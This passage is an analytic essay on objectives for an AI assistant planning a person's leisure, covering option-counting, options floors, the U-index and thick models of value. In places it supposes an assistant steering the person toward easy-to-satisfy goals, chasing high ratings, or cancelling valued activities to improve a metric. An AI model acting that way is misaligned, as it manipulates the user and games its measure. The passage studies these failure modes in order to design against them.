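This objective scores the quartet above blank waiting if the evening falls before H. Any evening after H gets credit only for the options it leaves open, so the quartet and blank waiting tie again.

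The boundary can also make the assistant reverse its advice. Suppose H is always 30 days ahead and w is 1. This Tuesday, the quartet scores 11.0 and the course 8.3, so the assistant keeps the evening free for music. For a Tuesday six weeks away, it compares only the quartet's 3.00 bits with the course's 3.32, and books the course. Two weeks later, that Tuesday falls before the boundary, the quartet scores higher again, and the assistant advises Ana to cancel the course.

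Another critic warned Cannell that any fixed cutoff would produce odd cases around it, and that a cutoff that adjusts to the situation would be hard to build. Cannell proposes instead to discount later options gradually, at about the rate people discount the future, so that the assistant would give up some distant options for nearer ones. But discounting alone can't separate the quartet from blank waiting, because both leave the same options at every point in the future. Cannell also accepts that heavy discounting would undermine his main argument, which holds only for the long term.

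### Weighting the goals Ana probably has

At the end of their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way between ignoring people's actual goals and inferring them. The robot would start out ignorant of these goals and learn about them as it goes. The plain sum over possible goals becomes an average weighted by the robot's current beliefs:

I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ

Here p(g) is the probability that Ana has goal g, and C(s, g) is still how capable she is of attaining it. If all eight goals are equally probable, every score is 3 bits lower than before and the ranking of states doesn't change, so the assistant behaves like the original. If one goal has probability 1, only that goal affects the score. By adjusting how quickly the robot learns and unlearns people's goals, a designer could choose anything between "a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant."

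The assistant's beliefs about what Ana wants separate playing from blank waiting only slightly. The two tied on the earlier list of eight goals, with γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2. With the same list and settings, if the assistant thinks it 50 percent likely that Ana wants to play and 1 percent likely that she wants to wait, playing scores 0.014 bits higher. Even if the assistant were certain that she wanted to play, the gap would be only 0.029 bits, because waiting still delays her by only one step.

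Beliefs help more if the goals have durations. Earlier, both evenings scored 3.17 bits with a list of one to six hours of playing and one to six hours of waiting. Suppose the assistant puts 90 percent of its belief on the playing goals and 10 percent on the waiting goals, spread evenly within each group. After an evening of playing, the goals Ana has attained or can still attain account for 95 percent of the belief, compared with 55 percent after an evening of waiting. The difference is log₂ (0.95 / 0.55), or 0.79 bits, and it comes from evidence about Ana, not from a designer's decision to leave waiting off the list.

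The score still depends only on whether she has reached one hour, then two, then three, so three hours of practising scales while watching the clock would count as much as three hours of playing Haydn with friends.

Relying on the assistant's beliefs about a person's goals also brings back the mistakes that option counting was meant to avoid. If Ana hasn't touched her viola for a year, the assistant may assign almost no probability to playing being one of her goals, and then count almost no loss if she sells the instrument. Unlearning would reduce this risk, because the assistant's beliefs would drift back toward neutrality and the old goal would regain some weight.

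Another weakness of the formula is that someone who wants only to sit on the sofa could have a perfect score. The highest possible score is 0 bits, and a person gets it when she is certain to attain whatever the assistant believes she wants. An assistant that could predict its own influence on Ana would therefore have a reason to steer her toward goals that are easy to satisfy. The neutral count gives no such reason, because its list of goals stays the same whatever she comes to want.

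### Options as a floor

An assistant could also protect options without trying to increase them:

choose the best action by some other standard, as long as options ≥ the floor

Heitzig and Potham briefly mention this form. Their robot could pursue some other quantity provided that people's long-term power never decreases, or never falls below its starting level.

If the other standard is Ana's own choice, a floor of 3 bits works well in the original example. All four evenings leave her with at least 3 bits, so the assistant objects to none of them and she decides. The rule doesn't rate the quartet above blank waiting, but it no longer gives the assistant a reason to prefer the course to either.

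The two conditions differ in whether she could later let her Spanish lapse to play more music. If her power may never decrease, she could not, because once the course has given her ten possible outcomes she has to keep all ten. If her power only has to stay at or above its starting level, she could, because she would still have her original eight.

Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. Suppose Ana breaks her wrist and can bring about only five outcomes, or 2.32 bits, whatever the assistant does. The assistant can't meet a floor of 3 bits, so the designer needs a rule for emergencies. Under the obvious rule, getting as close to the floor as possible, the assistant would be maximizing options again. It would plan Ana's weeks around recovery and retraining, and would give no weight to an evening at a concert while she was injured. A lower floor would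 make such cases rarer.

People also give up options gladly, as parents do, so Ana should be able to waive the floor. Heitzig and Potham's analysis of confirmations suggests how. In one example, a person wants a robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time. By their formula, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, asking her to confirm once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice does slightly worse than asking once, partly because of the delay. An assistant could likewise ask Ana once whether she means to go below the floor, and then do as she says.

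The rule doesn't protect options above the floor, so what happens to them depends on the other standard the assistant follows. If that standard were a company's sales, the assistant could let Ana fall from ten outcomes to eight without breaking the rule.

### Measuring how good the time is

That standard could be the quality of Ana's time, measured by asking her. Experience sampling does this, but its signals interrupt people. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman et al., 2004) introduced the day reconstruction method, which asks about the previous day. Participants first write a diary that divides the day into episodes and records what they did in each, then report how they felt during each episode and how strongly. The reports of 909 employed women in the United States closely matched established results from experience sampling, although the women were not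 a random sample.

Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, proposed summing up such reports in the U-index, "a misery index of sorts." It is the percentage of time a person spends in an unpleasant state, and USC Dornsife's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) defines an unpleasant state as one in which the strongest emotion is negative:

U-index = time in which the strongest feeling is negative ÷ total time

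Suppose Ana spends 30 minutes traveling home, 45 minutes at dinner and 150 minutes playing in a quartet. On the way home, her irritation (4) is stronger than any pleasant feeling (2). At dinner and while playing, enjoyment is her strongest feeling, although the finale frustrates her a little. Her U-index for the evening is 30/225, or 13 percent. If she spends the 150 minutes waiting instead, and feels more restless than calm, her U-index is 180/225, or 80 percent.

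For the index, Ana only has to rank her own feelings within each episode. If she gives high numbers to everything and her neighbor gives low ones, we can still tell which feeling was strongest in each episode. Nobody has to assume that her 4 means the same as his 4, or that a feeling of 4 is twice as strong as a feeling of 2.

However, the index doesn't measure how good a pleasant hour is. If Ana feels calm while she waits, the waiting adds nothing to her U-index, so that evening scores the same as the one with the quartet. The index would also count a hard rehearsal as unpleasant if frustration were her strongest feeling, even if she very much wanted to be there. An assistant that minimized the index would have a reason to cancel such rehearsals, as well as visits to a sick friend.

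Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, who invented the U-index, make no claim that would justify using it this way. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), they write that they did not try to measure every aspect of well-being. They developed the index for National Time Accounting, which combines data on how people spend their time with reports of how they feel.

A designer might therefore prefer a positive measure, such as absorption. Suppose Ana rates her absorption in the quartet at 6 out of 7, and the quartet stops after three hours because everyone has to get home. She rates a game on her phone at 5, but she can play it for five hours. An assistant that multiplies absorption by hours would give the quartet 18 points and the game 25, so it would suggest the game. A slot machine that she rated at 6 and played for five hours would get 30.

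Something similar already happens on a large scale, according to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Companies tune recommendation engines to keep users on a platform longer, which can trap people in compulsive scrolling that undermines their deeper goals. In the paper's account, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics for the recommender system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. Asking Ana how she felt is better than counting her clicks, but an assistant that maximized her ratings would still favor whatever produced high ones, and having to rate every evening might spoil some of them.

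### Recording why she values it

Edelman and colleagues think the trouble starts with how designers represent what people care about. They usually use a preference ordering, which records that a person prefers A to B and B to C. The ordering looks the same whether those preferences come from the person's values, an impulse, social pressure or an addiction. It also can't easily show why someone values something, such as honesty *because* it enables trust, family *as part of* a good life, or health *in order to* be there for her children.

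An assistant would need these distinctions to recognize leisure. If it knows only that Ana prefers the quartet to the course, it can't tell what to suggest on an evening when the cellist is ill. She might be just as happy with a dinner if she plays to see her friends, but a string trio would suit her better if she plays for the sake of Haydn.

Edelman and colleagues argue that plain-language instructions aren't enough either. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Similarly, an assistant told to "support Ana's leisure" might book a spa, a course or nothing.

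Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. One version treats values as criteria integral to flourishing in some part of life, so it would exclude acquiring wealth, which is merely instrumental. This version is close to Aristotle's idea of activities worth choosing for themselves.

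Edelman and colleagues also describe a working example by Klingefjord and co-authors, in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices. The questions are meant to get past slogans to what people pay attention to when they make choices that are meaningful to them. Ana might say that she listens for the moment when four players breathe together, and for whether everyone is enjoying themselves. Blank waiting offers neither, and neither does a slot machine, however absorbing it is. This method can therefore distinguish playing in the quartet from both, which neither the U-index nor a measure of absorption does reliably.

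Thick models have their own weaknesses. Edelman and colleagues admit that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also warn that in long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to distinguish what users want from what the model suggested and they accepted. They raise this as a problem for plain-language values, but it seems to apply to interviews conducted by a language model too. Ana might agree that she plays for "creative growth" because the interviewer offered her the phrase.

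In 2025, Heitzig and Potham objected that the approach demands too much understanding from the AI. Citing an earlier version of the paper, with Ryan Lowe as first author, they wrote that a values-based approach requires "an even more semantic world understanding," meaning a grasp of what things mean to people. Their own measure relies mostly on structure, such as which actions are possible and how likely each is to lead to a given state. An assistant can learn facts of this kind, like the rehearsal room being open on Tuesdays, without knowing what friendship is.

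The objection is reasonable, because an assistant that misunderstands friendship could do more harm than one that only preserves people's options. But Heitzig and Potham's own measure also depends on meaning to some extent. They expect designers to take the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, so a model would have to recognize "playing in a quartet" as something a person might want. The two sides also share an author, since Heitzig co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*.

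### Which changes fit together

A floor under options works well with a rich description of what Ana values. The description guides the assistant's choices above the floor, and the floor is a safeguard in case the assistant has misunderstood her. With a floor of six outcomes, or 2.58 bits, all four of her evenings are acceptable, so the assistant could rank its suggestions by what she has said she cares about. It would recommend the course if Spanish mattered to her, but not just because the course adds 0.32 bits.

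This combination makes the weight w unnecessary. The designer still has to choose a number, but a minimum is easier to discuss than an exchange rate. Ana can say that she always wants to be able to visit her sister, keep her job and change her mind about the viola, but she would find it much harder to say how many good evenings one bit is worth. A bonus for options above the minimum would again give the assistant a reason to nudge her toward the course.

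The assistant's beliefs about Ana's goals can help set the floor, as long as they aren't its only basis. Without them, the assistant could keep her above the floor with options nobody wants, such as switches that affect none of her goals. Giving more weight to what she plausibly wants prevents this, and giving every other goal a small guaranteed weight prevents the assistant from disregarding the viola because she hasn't played it for a year.

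The assistant could stop relying on its beliefs when they are clearly failing. Du and colleagues point out that their goal-guessing assistant could have recovered from its failures by switching to empowerment, because an assistant trying to increase the person's options would have moved the block off her goal. If Ana turns down one suggestion after another, the assistant could likewise stop guessing and show her a wider range of things to do.

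The boundary between near and far matters less in this design. The assistant can use Ana's values for any date she has views about, and the floor protects her options at every date, including those too distant for anyone to know what she will want.

Day reconstruction would be more useful as an occasional check than as a target. Every few months, Ana could describe a few recent days, and she or the designer could compare the evenings the assistant suggested with those she chose without it. If the suggested evenings were consistently worse, the assistant's picture of her values would need correcting. The assistant should not be rewarded for high ratings, because that would give it a reason to pursue the ratings themselves.

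None of these papers tests such a combination, but it would change how an assistant handles choices that use up options. If Ana wanted to sell her car to buy a better viola, the assistant would check whether she could still get to work and to her sister's. If the sale took her below the floor, it would ask her once whether she was sure, then help her find a buyer.
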